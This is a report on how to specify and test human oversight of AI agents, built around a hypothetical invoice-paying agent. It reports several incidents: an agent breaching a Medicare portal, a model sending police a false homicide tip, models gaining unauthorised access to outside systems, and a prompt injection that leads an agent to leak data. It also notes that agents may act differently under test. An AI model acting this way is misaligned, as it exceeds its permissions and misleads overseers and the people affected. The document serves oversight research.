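The overseer's information is measured by proxy, because a tester can only sample what she knows. A tester could directly measure whether a fact appears on the overseer's screen, but she may not have taken it in. Competence is also measured by proxy, because tests use planted errors and real errors may be subtler. Predictability is likewise measured on test cases that may not match real use, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

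Responsibility could arguably go under judgement, because whether someone deserves blame is a moral question, and a court might well disagree with the company. A tester can still trace an order to a person and check whether that person had the authority, training and time to stop it. The records are worth testing because nobody can be held responsible for an order that can't be traced to a person.

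### Control as a timely, informed choice

The NATO research that produced the six dimensions also produced a working description of control. According to Boardman and McNeish, people have control if they can make "informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they don't.

This is a good starting point for a specification because most of it passes the four questions. "Sufficient time" can be tested because the description also mentions preventing an undesired effect. The time is sufficient if the choice takes effect before the harm occurs, which for the invoice agent means within 10 minutes. An earlier version referred to "the best possible operational outcomes", which would be much harder to test because the tester would have to know which outcome was best.

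Like the Geneva report and the FDA's fourth criterion, the description covers only what people *can* do, so a specification needs a separate requirement for what overseers actually do.

What "informed" means depends on when the person acts. From the Dutch research organisation TNO and the University of New South Wales, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe five patterns of control:

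- **Real-time control by one person**, who has to understand the current situation.
- **Real-time control by a team**, whose members can each know a part as long as together they know the whole.
- **Control in advance through precise instructions**, for which the person has to foresee the situations the machine will meet.
- **Control in advance through a goal**, for which the person also has to understand how the machine turns goals into actions.
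- **Human-machine teaming**, in which people and machines coordinate when they need to, and people have good grounds to trust the machine. Van Diggelen and colleagues thought this was not yet feasible.

They give the example of a drone that photographs a village along a route its operator chose to avoid sacred buildings. If the drone comes across an unforeseen funeral procession, the operator may have lost control of it, even though it is following its instructions perfectly. The Harpy, a weapon that circles in search of a radar signature, has a fixed maximum flight time of two hours, partly so that its user doesn't have to foresee what happens after that.

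The invoice agent combines two of the patterns. The company gives it a goal in advance, and the overseer supervises it in real time. She therefore needs to know what is happening now, and someone must have foreseen what the agent would do in cases such as two invoices for the same delivery. If the company tests only whether the overseer knows what is on her screen, it has not tested that foresight, which its control also depends on.

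van Diggelen and colleagues advise using the simpler patterns unless there is a compelling reason not to, such as poor communications or a pace that people can't match. This is sensible advice for companies too, although the pace of an office agent is often something the company chose.

Military research still lacks agreed measures of meaningful human control. A symposium summary from NATO's science and technology organisation (STO) calls for "robust evaluation metrics".

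### Tracking, tracing and the four properties

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set a more demanding standard in 2018, because they wanted control to settle who is morally responsible. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason if changing the reason would change the system's behavior.

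A tester can check part of the definition when it is put this way. The tester gives the invoice agent the same invoice twice, but the second time adds a note that the goods arrived broken. The agent should hold the second payment. The tester also changes things that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the supplier's logo, and checks that the decision stays the same. With enough pairs, the tester can measure how often the agent misses a relevant reason and how often an irrelevant detail changes its decision.

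The test is less useful when the reasons apply to a whole pattern of actions. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which bear closely on a single action, from distal ones, such as long-term plans and values. In their example, a secretary agent has a good reason for each meeting it turns down, but over a week it mostly turns down students, whom its owner is committed to supervising. The invoice agent could similarly delay mostly invoices from small suppliers, whose paperwork is often messier, and the overseer might approve every delay. A monthly comparison would reveal the pattern only if someone thought to compare suppliers by size.

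The tracing condition requires at least one person with a proper technical and moral understanding of the system. An organisation can easily fail this without noticing when that understanding is split between people. For example, the engineer may know how the agent matches invoices but not how fraudsters change bank details, while the finance manager knows about fraud but not about the agent. A tester could discover this by asking each of them what the agent would do with a changed account number and who would suffer if the agent got it wrong.

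The paper *Meaningful human control* turns the two conditions into four properties that designers can work with. Applied to the invoice agent, they would look roughly like this:

- **An explicit moral domain.** The company writes down where the agent can operate and where it ought to. The agent may pay approved suppliers, for example, but may not settle disputes. A tester can submit a disputed invoice and see whether the agent hands it over.
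- **Compatible representations.** The overseer and the agent have consistent pictures of the task and of each other's role. If the agent is waiting for her approval while she thinks it has already paid, they don't.
- **Matching ability, authority and responsibility.** Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. An overseer who answers for payments she isn't allowed to cancel fails on authority. If she is allowed to cancel them but has no time to read them, she fails on ability.
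- **Links between actions and people.** For any payment, the company can find the human decisions behind it, and the people who made them knew at the time that they were responsible.

The rule on ability, authority and responsibility is probably the most useful for a specification, because a tester can look for a mismatch without first deciding how much control is enough. The moral domain is only partly checkable. *Meaningful human control* rejects a yes-or-no check of whether an agent stays within that domain, because people disagree about values and its boundaries are blurred.

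The paper presents all four properties as necessary but not sufficient. It supplies these properties and some methods for a checkable requirement, but no thresholds for how much of each property a system needs.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) maps everyone and everything that can influence a system, ordered by distance from it. The user, the technology and any remote supervisor are closest, followed by designers, trainers and the surroundings, and then by regulators and society. For each, Calvert asks what control they can exert and how they could improve the system after something goes wrong.

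This would help the invoice company find people it had forgotten, such as the software supplier that can change the agent's model overnight. Calvert criticises an earlier framework for weapons, Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), for focusing on the operator and leaving out such people. One of Calvert's nine principles, redundancy, was also missing from the theory. For the invoice agent, redundancy could be a separate program that blocks duplicate payments even when the agent and the overseer both miss them.

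The framework consists of a map and a list of questions, so it has no pass marks either. Calvert reports that earlier researchers studying automated driving scored the tracing condition by rating how much meaningful control each person involved could exert. Such a score can help compare two designs, but someone still has to decide what score is high enough. Tracking was harder to measure, and Calvert leaves the relevant reasons to be defined and validated for each system.

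The review also describes Amoroso and Tamburrini's "if-then" rules for weapons, in which the mission, place and manner of use determine what a human has to do. This form suits agents well. For example, a tester can check in an afternoon whether an agent follows the rule "If the supplier's bank details changed this week, a person approves the payment."

### Can a test detect responsiveness to reasons?

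A philosopher might object that meaningful control can't be measured, because it requires a system to respond to human reasons, and instruments can't measure reasons. Baum and colleagues want to make tracking practical, but they supply much of the argument for this objection. Following the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, they assume that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. For example, a supplier's money trouble is a reason to pay quickly if the goods have arrived, but a reason to wait if the company is paying in advance for goods that may never come. A list of rules can cover this case, but there will always be exceptions it doesn't cover.

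Veluwenkamp, whose work they discuss, adds that the system has to track the reasons that really count, not just those that motivate the person in charge. Suppose a manager tells the invoice agent to delay small suppliers because they can't afford to sue. The agent might follow this instruction flawlessly and pass every paired test, but in Veluwenkamp's view it would not be under meaningful control. He also raises a problem for the theory. If some reasons apply equally to everyone, tracking them doesn't show whose control the system is under.

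Baum and colleagues answer that problem by tying reasons to roles. The finance manager has duties to suppliers and to the company because of her job, so an agent that tracks those duties is tracking *her* reasons. They respond to the objection about endless exceptions by saying that nobody needs a complete list, because the person in charge keeps revising it. They accept that reasonable people would write different lists.

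van Diggelen and colleagues take a harder line, arguing that meaningful human control can serve its moral purpose only if people define it by "specific and measurable criteria". This is right about time, scope and the overseer's performance, where a vague standard mostly protects whoever built the system. As a claim about the whole concept it goes too far, since the manager who exploits small suppliers could meet every measurable criterion in the table.

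As the objection shows, a test of tracking can cover only reasons that somebody has written down. Testing those is still useful, because an agent that ignores even the written reasons has plainly failed. To find reasons missing from the list, the company can require a quarterly review in which named people, including someone who speaks for the suppliers, look at a month of payments and decide whether the list needs to change. A tester can check that they met, what they saw and whether the agent's instructions changed afterwards. If they decide that small suppliers should be paid within two weeks, the tester has a new property to measure.

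## Measuring the time to intervene

An overseer who spots a harmful action still has to stop it before the harm becomes permanent. The intervention window is the time from the first sign of the harmful action to the moment when nobody can prevent or undo the harm. For the hypothetical invoice agent, the window opens when a wrong payment order reaches the bank and closes 10 minutes later, when the company loses the right to cancel it.

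Software and people both use up part of that window. The margin is what they leave:

margin = intervention window − (time to detect + alert + notice + decide + send the command + reach a safe state)

A safe state is one in which the agent has stopped and leaving it alone causes no further harm. If the margin is negative, the overseer's control over that action is nominal, however careful she is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control", and the margin is one way to test whether the button provides that control.

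### The margin for one wrong payment

Suppose the company's monitoring software takes 30 seconds to detect a wrong order and put an alert on the overseer's screen. She is reading another agent's log, so she needs 120 seconds to notice the alert. She then spends 180 seconds comparing the order with the invoice and deciding what to do. Cancelling the order and halting the agent takes 15 seconds.

30 + 120 + 180 + 15 = 345 seconds

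600 − 345 = 255 seconds of margin

The agent sends an order every minute, so it sends five more in the meantime. If the same fault affects all six, the overseer has to cancel them all, and the bank will still accept every cancellation.

The overseer accounts for 300 of the 345 seconds. Making the software twice as fast would save only about 22 seconds, while a louder alert or a clearer screen might save a minute or more.

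### Timing each part

A tester needs a start and an end for every part of the chain. For the invoice agent they could be:

| Part | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The bank receives a wrong order that the tester planted | The software flags the order | The tester starts at the flag and misses slow detection |
| Alert | The software flags the order | The alert appears on the overseer's screen | The tester counts an email as delivered when it leaves the server |
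| Notice | The alert appears | The overseer opens it | She knows that a test is under way |
| Decide | She opens the alert | She presses "cancel" or "allow" | A quick wrong decision counts as a success |
| Send | She presses "cancel" | The payment system receives the command | The tester uses an idle network |
| Reach a safe state | The payment system receives the command | The bank confirms the cancellation and the agent has stopped | The tester relies on the agent's own message that it has stopped |

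All the timestamps should come from one clock, or from clocks that the tester has compared. Suppose the software takes 30 seconds to detect the error. If the bank's clock is 30 seconds ahead of the company's, detection will appear to take no time, and if it is 30 seconds behind, detection will appear to take 60 seconds.

The boundary between noticing and deciding is somewhat arbitrary. The overseer may open an alert while still thinking about something else, and the log can't show when she began to pay attention. This matters less if the requirement covers the total time, because the bank's deadline doesn't depend on how she divides her time between the two.

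### Why the slow cases matter more than the average

Suppose the overseer notices nine alerts out of ten after 60 seconds but takes 660 seconds to notice the tenth, because she is on the phone. Her average time to notice an alert is still 120 seconds, and the average margin is still 255 seconds. But the tenth case takes 885 seconds from start to finish, by which time the money has gone.

A requirement should therefore limit the share of late trials, not the average time. The tester also has to decide beforehand how to treat alerts that the overseer never answers. These have no response time, but they should count as late, because a result that leaves them out describes only the alerts she answered.

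As with the FDA's trial participants, it takes 59 trials without a late intervention to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of interventions are late. But 59 alerts to the same person on one quiet morning would be weak evidence of response times on a Friday afternoon at the end of the financial year.

Timing each part separately and adding up the results takes less work, but it can hide failures. For example, the overseer might occasionally take an extra 150 seconds to notice an alert, and occasionally take an extra 150 seconds to decide what to do. Either delay alone would leave her 105 seconds to spare, but both together would make her 45 seconds late. If each delay affects 10% of alerts and they are unrelated, they coincide for 1% of alerts. If busy afternoons cause both, they could coincide for as many as 10%. If one team timed noticing and another timed deciding on a different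 day, they would get the same figures in both cases.

Separate tests also miss what happens between the parts. The overseer may notice the alert promptly and then find that the payment system has logged her out. Nobody was responsible for timing the login, so the results leave it out. The tester should therefore plant a wrong order, start the clock, and stop it only when the bank confirms the cancellation. The separate timings are still useful for finding which part was slow.

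### Several alarms at once

The calculation so far gives the overseer one alarm at a time, but she watches five agents. If three of them raise alarms together and she needs 180 seconds for each decision, the alarms take:

- first: 30 + 120 + 180 + 15 = 345 seconds
- second: 30 + 120 + 360 + 15 = 525 seconds
- third: 30 + 120 + 540 + 15 = 705 seconds

Her response to the third agent misses the deadline by 105 seconds. If that agent has been making the same mistake on every order, its first two payments can no longer be recalled by the time she halts it. If all five agents raised alarms at once, she would have to make each decision in 87 seconds to meet the deadline.

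Alarms that start at different times can also cause this problem. The five agents send 300 orders an hour. If 2% of the orders raise an alarm, at random times, the overseer gets six alarms an hour and spends 18 minutes on them. By the standard formula for a queue with random arrivals and a fixed handling time, about 3% of alarms then miss the bank's deadline. If 4% of orders raise an alarm, she is busy for 36 minutes an hour and about 19% of alarms are late. A manager who saw only that she still had 24 free minutes an hour might well give her a sixth agent.

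False alarms add to this load, because she has to open them to find out that they are false. Real alarms are likely to cluster more than the formula assumes. If a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, all five agents may start misreading them the same morning. The end-to-end test should therefore include trials with several alarms at once, and the specification should state how many the overseer must be able to handle.

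### What a car does when the driver doesn't answer

Car regulators have had to set numbers for a similar handover. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake within a lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists that have a barrier between opposing traffic. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record.

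When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a "transition demand". It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system starts to bring the car to a stop, but it must keep driving until at least 10 seconds after the demand began. It may begin stopping immediately only if the car or the system has a severe failure.

The 10 seconds are the shortest time the car must normally wait for the driver to take over. They are not a measurement of how quickly drivers respond or a deadline for the driver. For how long a driver needs, the regulation requires only "sufficient time" for a safe transition, which is no easier to check than "timely".

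The regulation is checkable because of how it treats a driver who never responds. When the system can predict that the driver will have to take over, for example at a motorway exit, it must request the takeover early enough that the car could stop before the exit without the driver's help. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally lets the car aim for during such a stop, takes another 9 seconds and about 160 metres. A car that holds its speed until it brakes must therefore make the request at least 520 metres before the exit. A tester can check this on a track without knowing how drivers react.

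The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is unavailable, the car gives a warning, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who fell asleep just after passing the check could travel for 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at top speed, before the car began to stop. This delay is acceptable only because the system keeps driving competently in the meantime.

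If the car can avoid a collision only by braking hard, at 5 metres per second squared or more, the regulation requires it to brake or swerve without involving the driver.

The invoice company could copy most of this. Its software could cancel any flagged order that the overseer hasn't decided on within 540 seconds. The order behind the third alarm would then be cancelled even though she never got to it, but the rule would sometimes delay a correct payment. The software could also stop all five agents when nobody has touched the overseer's keyboard for five minutes. With both rules, a slow response would delay payments rather than lose the company money.

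These figures come from the version of Regulation 157 that took effect in January 2023. A Council of the European Union document lists the regulation among those that the UN's vehicle forum might amend in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems that month. Anyone who uses these figures should check the current text first.

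### Twenty seconds per target

A weakness of the margin formula is that it rewards haste. If the invoice overseer spent 20 seconds on each decision instead of 180, her margin would rise from 255 to 415 seconds, although she would hardly be checking anything.

The best-known allegation of this kind comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported on Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence allegedly used to rate people as possible militants. The magazine's follow-up article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, repeats that intelligence officers admitted spending only 20 seconds authorising each strike. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes one source who called this a "rubber stamp".

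Fortune (2024) summarised further claims by the same unnamed sources but could not verify them. The sources said that the list had at one point held as many as 37,000 people, that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate, and that officers mostly just confirmed that the target was a man.

The Israeli military rejected the allegations in a statement to the Guardian, denying that it uses an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It added that its directives require analysts to "conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The statement does not mention how long an examination takes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge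 the reports without access to the military's systems.

The two accounts contradict each other about the system's purpose. Their descriptions of the review partly cover different things, because the sources described what officers did and the military described what its directives require. These descriptions could both be true if the directives require an independent examination and officers spend 20 seconds on it.

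If the military recorded when an officer opened and approved each file, the timestamps could settle how long the reviews took. One person would need about 206 hours to spend 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names, and nearly 6,200 hours to spend ten minutes on each. A commander who wants a list that long finished in a week has in effect set the review time, whatever the directive requires.

The share of targets that officers rejected would be a better indicator of review quality than duration alone, since an officer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. If about one name in ten was wrong, as the sources claimed, careful reviewers should have rejected about one in ten. A much lower rate would suggest that they were mostly approving whatever they received.

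A tester can apply the same idea to the invoice agent by accepting a trial only if the overseer made the right decision in time, so the overseer gains nothing by hurrying.

### When detection takes months

In the examples so far, an alert arrives within seconds. In several real incidents in 2026, the companies running the agents took weeks or months to find out that anything had happened.

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency Services Australia runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

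| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 19 June: the breach | 12 August: OpenAI's security team has recorded it by this date | At most 54 days |
| Reporting | 12 August | 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| Receiving | 10 September, 2.42 am | 11 September, 2.12 pm: staff see the email | About 35 hours |
| Confirming | 11 September | 15 September: staff confirm the flaw in the portal | 4 days |

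The breach happened between about four and five in the morning, so people would probably have had to act within the hour to stop it. Detection alone took up to 54 days, so the margin would have been far below zero even if every later step had been instantaneous.

Faster reporting could not have prevented the breach, but it would have shortened the 12 weeks in which the agency didn't know its portal had a flaw. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the incident and concedes that it should have handled its response better.

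The 35 hours show that sending an alert doesn't mean anyone has noticed it. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials didn't hear until nine days after the email.

On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police about it 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about the tip until then, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the records of their unsolved murder website, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

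Most of that delay seems to have passed before Anthropic discovered the tip. Ava Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that the discovery came more than two months after the model sent the tip. If that is right, less than three weeks passed between discovery and reporting. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. In Philadelphia, this was partly because the website marked the tip as spam; no overseer at either end stepped in.

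A third case took longer still. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. One dated from January 2026, but the company found it only in August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and an automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million for closer review. Reviewing those at one minute each would take a person about 153,000 hours, so Anthropic had Claude do it.

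Hiring more overseers would have done little in any of these cases, because nobody had an alert to respond to. A specification should set one limit on the time from the wrong action to its discovery, and another on the time from discovery to telling the people affected. If it only requires companies to report incidents within three days of discovery, a company that takes seven months to discover one can still comply.

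The limits on detection and reporting need different tests. A checker can test reporting by comparing the dates in the company's records. Those records make detection look better than it is, because incidents that nobody has found yet have no detection time to include in the average. To test detection, the checker can plant harmless wrong actions and record how many the company finds and how soon.

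The same reasoning applies to an overseer who gets no alerts and only checks the log now and then. In the invoice example, she needs 195 seconds to decide on an order and cancel it, so she must see a wrong order within 405 seconds after it is sent. If she checks the log once an hour, she can cancel only the wrong orders sent in the 405 seconds before each check, or about 11% of them, even if she spots every error instantly.

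### When no person can be fast enough

Some windows are too short for anyone to intervene. The invoice company's software alone takes 45 seconds, so if the bank allowed only 60 seconds for cancellations, the overseer would have 15 seconds to notice the alert, read the invoice and decide. If the bank paid instantly, she would have no time at all. Medical alarm standards classify harm that happens this quickly as "immediate", meaning that an alarm cannot be expected to bring help in time.

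The easiest remedy is often to give the overseer more time. The company could hold every order for an hour before sending it to the bank. Suppliers who normally wait 30 days for their money would hardly notice, and the overseer could deal with three or even ten alarms at once without missing a deadline. Delays like this are possible in much office work, but not for a weapon under missile attack.

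If an action can't wait for a human, software has to stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a human. The human can take her time because the model has already stopped. This helps only with actions the classifier recognises, so the figure to test is its miss rate instead of the overseer's reaction time.

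Where the software may also miss a harmful action, a limit set beforehand has to replace intervention. An agent's "time horizon" is a poor basis for that limit. The term means the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that this measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can safely be left unattended. An agent with a time horizon of eight hours can still send a wrong payment in its first minute. For the invoice agent, a cap on the value of each payment would limit the loss however slow the overseer was, and a tester could check it by submitting an invoice for one dollar over the cap.

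## Specifying and testing the information given to the overseer

An overseer needs enough information as well as enough time. If the screen at the hypothetical invoice company shows only "Approve this payment?", having three minutes instead of three seconds hardly helps her decide. An information requirement must specify what she needs to know, by when, and how accurate the information must be.

### What the overseer must know

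Suppose the company requires a person to approve any payment to a supplier whose bank details changed that week, and the agent prepares such an order for $18,400. The overseer needs to know five things:

| She must know | Content | Timing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent is about to do | Supplier, account number and amount, copied from the order itself | Before the order goes to the bank, and again if anything in it changes | Identical to the order the bank receives |
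| On what grounds | Links to the invoice, purchase order and delivery note, and to the message that changed the account | On the same screen as the request | Every stated fact matches the linked document |
| With what effect | What the payment does in combination with earlier steps, and when it becomes final | Recalculated when the request appears | A checker gets the same result from the bank's and the company's records |
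| How sure the agent is | Facts it guessed or could not find, and its estimate that the order is correct | Before she decides | Of the orders marked 95% sure, about 95% turn out correct |
| What the alternatives are | Holding the payment or phoning the supplier, with the cost of each | While each is still possible | Every option works when a tester chooses it |

The company can check the agent's confidence only over many orders. If the agent marks 200 orders as 95% sure, about 10 should turn out wrong. If 30 do, the agent is overconfident and the overseer has been wrongly reassured. Even an accurate percentage doesn't show her what to check, so the list of guesses is probably more useful. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a planning tool for coding agents, notes that a list of steps shows what an agent intends to do but not which steps rest on guesses.

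Alternatives matter because "approve" and "reject" are often both poor choices. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent that operates a web browser, and four wanted a response other than accepting or rejecting its proposals. The invoice overseer's best response is probably to phone the supplier on a number the company already had, and neither button lets her do that.

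### Plans, single steps and notices

An overseer who approves only the plan can't catch a detail that goes wrong later. For example, "Pay all matched invoices by Friday" may be a good plan on Monday, but on Thursday a forged email could lead the agent to put the wrong account number in a payment order.

People may not read plans carefully. *Waypoint* cites a coding tool whose users approved 82% of the plans it generated, but notes that approval doesn't establish how well the users understood the plans. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

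A different weakness of approving each step separately is that a request may not show what makes the step forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows that tool and that recipient, and the file name looks harmless, but the request does not show that the file contains the raw rows the user said not to send.

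An approval request that comes after the act only notifies the overseer. This is easy to miss when the decisive act comes some time before the payment. Suppose the agent replaces the account number in the supplier file on Tuesday and on Friday asks for approval to pay. The money hasn't left yet, but the forged number now looks like the number on file. A tester can list the actions that determine where the money goes and check whether each came before its approval request. Any that did counts as unapproved, whatever the screen shows.

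In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that asking users to confirm at intermediate steps cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

### Showing the combined effect

Hossain and colleagues tested how much better people decide when an approval screen connects a request to earlier steps. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the screen, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

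| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

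Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The added benefit of the linked statement over the full log is less certain. After adjustment, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement.

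Even with the best screen, the volunteers let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the trials contained one. An overseer who sees one unsafe request in a thousand would probably be less alert. The better screens also took about twice as long to read as the short prompt, and that time has to fit inside the intervention window.

### Shown, true and understood

A tester has to check whether the screen showed the information, whether the information was true and complete, and whether the overseer understood it. These three checks are easy to confuse.

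The simplest test is to check what the screen showed. The tester captures the screen at each request and ticks off the required items. An item should count only if the overseer can see it without scrolling or opening another program. The FDA's criterion that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation is mostly a test of this kind.

The tester checks whether the information is true by comparing the screen with records that don't come from the agent. If 299 randomly chosen screens contain no mismatch, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of mismatches is below 1%. Truth needs a separate test because an overseer can see and understand a report that is false. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant ordering a pizza read in the agent's log that the cart held three items and believed it, but the cart held only two.

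Omissions are harder to find, because nothing on the screen is false. Another task in the same study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. For the invoice agent, a tester could prepare 20 orders, each with one awkward fact such as a missing delivery note or a guessed tax rate, and count how many of those facts reach the overseer's screen.

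If an item is missing from the overseer's screen, the company has to change the display, and if an item is false, the company has to change the data source. An overseer who misreads a true and complete screen may need a better layout, more training or fewer agents to watch.

### Freezing the task to ask questions

The standard way to measure understanding comes from flight simulators. The engineer Mica Endsley developed it to measure pilots' situation awareness, which in her account has three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. The method is called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. For the invoice overseer it would work like this:

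1. The tester runs an ordinary shift on a copy of the system, so that no real payment goes out while the task is frozen.
2. At random moments, without warning, the tester freezes the task and blanks the screens.
3. The overseer answers a few questions from memory, and the task resumes.
4. The tester scores her answers against the records as they stood at the moment of the freeze.

A question set for the $18,400 order might include:

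| Level | Question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Which agents are waiting for you? | System log |
| Noticing | Will the money go to the supplier's old account or the new one? | The payment order |
| Understanding | What evidence is there that the supplier asked for the change? | The original email and the supplier file |
| Understanding | Which facts about this order did the agent guess? | The tester's notes on the prepared order |
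| Predicting | What happens to the order if you do nothing? | The company's approval rule |
| Predicting | If you approve it, how long do you have to change your mind? | The bank's 10-minute limit |

Some of the prepared orders should come with a false report from the agent, so that an overseer who merely repeats the report will get those questions wrong.

Yes-or-no questions flatter the overseer, because she can guess. If she knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, her expected score is

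*k* + (1 − *k*)/2

A score of 80% therefore means she knows only 60% of the answers. Open questions mostly avoid this inflation. The specification should also set a separate threshold for each critical question, because she could average 90% and still never know when a payment becomes final.

The questions teach the overseer what to watch for, so results from later freezes may overstate what she would normally notice. They also test her memory, although in real work she could look up some of the answers in a few seconds. The tester can allow for this by leaving the screens on in some trials and timing her answers.

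### Whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

Companies often try to inform overseers by having the AI explain its answers. An explanation can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, or it can persuade them to accept an answer whether or not it is right. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if it includes both right and wrong answers and reports the results for each separately.

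In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how the information shown with an AI model's answers affects people's reliance on them. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model included links to sources or when its explanations contradicted themselves.

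An overseer often can't check an AI's answer herself. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) recreated this situation by giving high-school graduates science and maths problems from a very hard entrance exam. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. Each group had 25 people.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
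|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that written reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points but hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones, while the one-sided argument raised both. Presenting arguments for and against did best, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

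Other recent experiments mostly agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people new to AI who read text explanations switched to the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when it corrected their mistake and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations had no effect on overreliance, although participants rated them as helpful.

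By contrast, *LLM4Trust* (2026) reported that explanations made 20 volunteers 28.97% more accurate at judging whom to trust. But overall accuracy can't show whether people understood the explanations or were merely persuaded by them. If an AI model is right nine times in ten, people who believe everything it tells them will score 90%.

The content of an explanation probably matters more than whether one is given. In a second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people reviewed an agent's finished answers in three formats. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who missed an error often said the process had looked reasonable. A third study, also with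 12 people, tested a new design based on the list. It helped people find errors faster but not meaningfully more often, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

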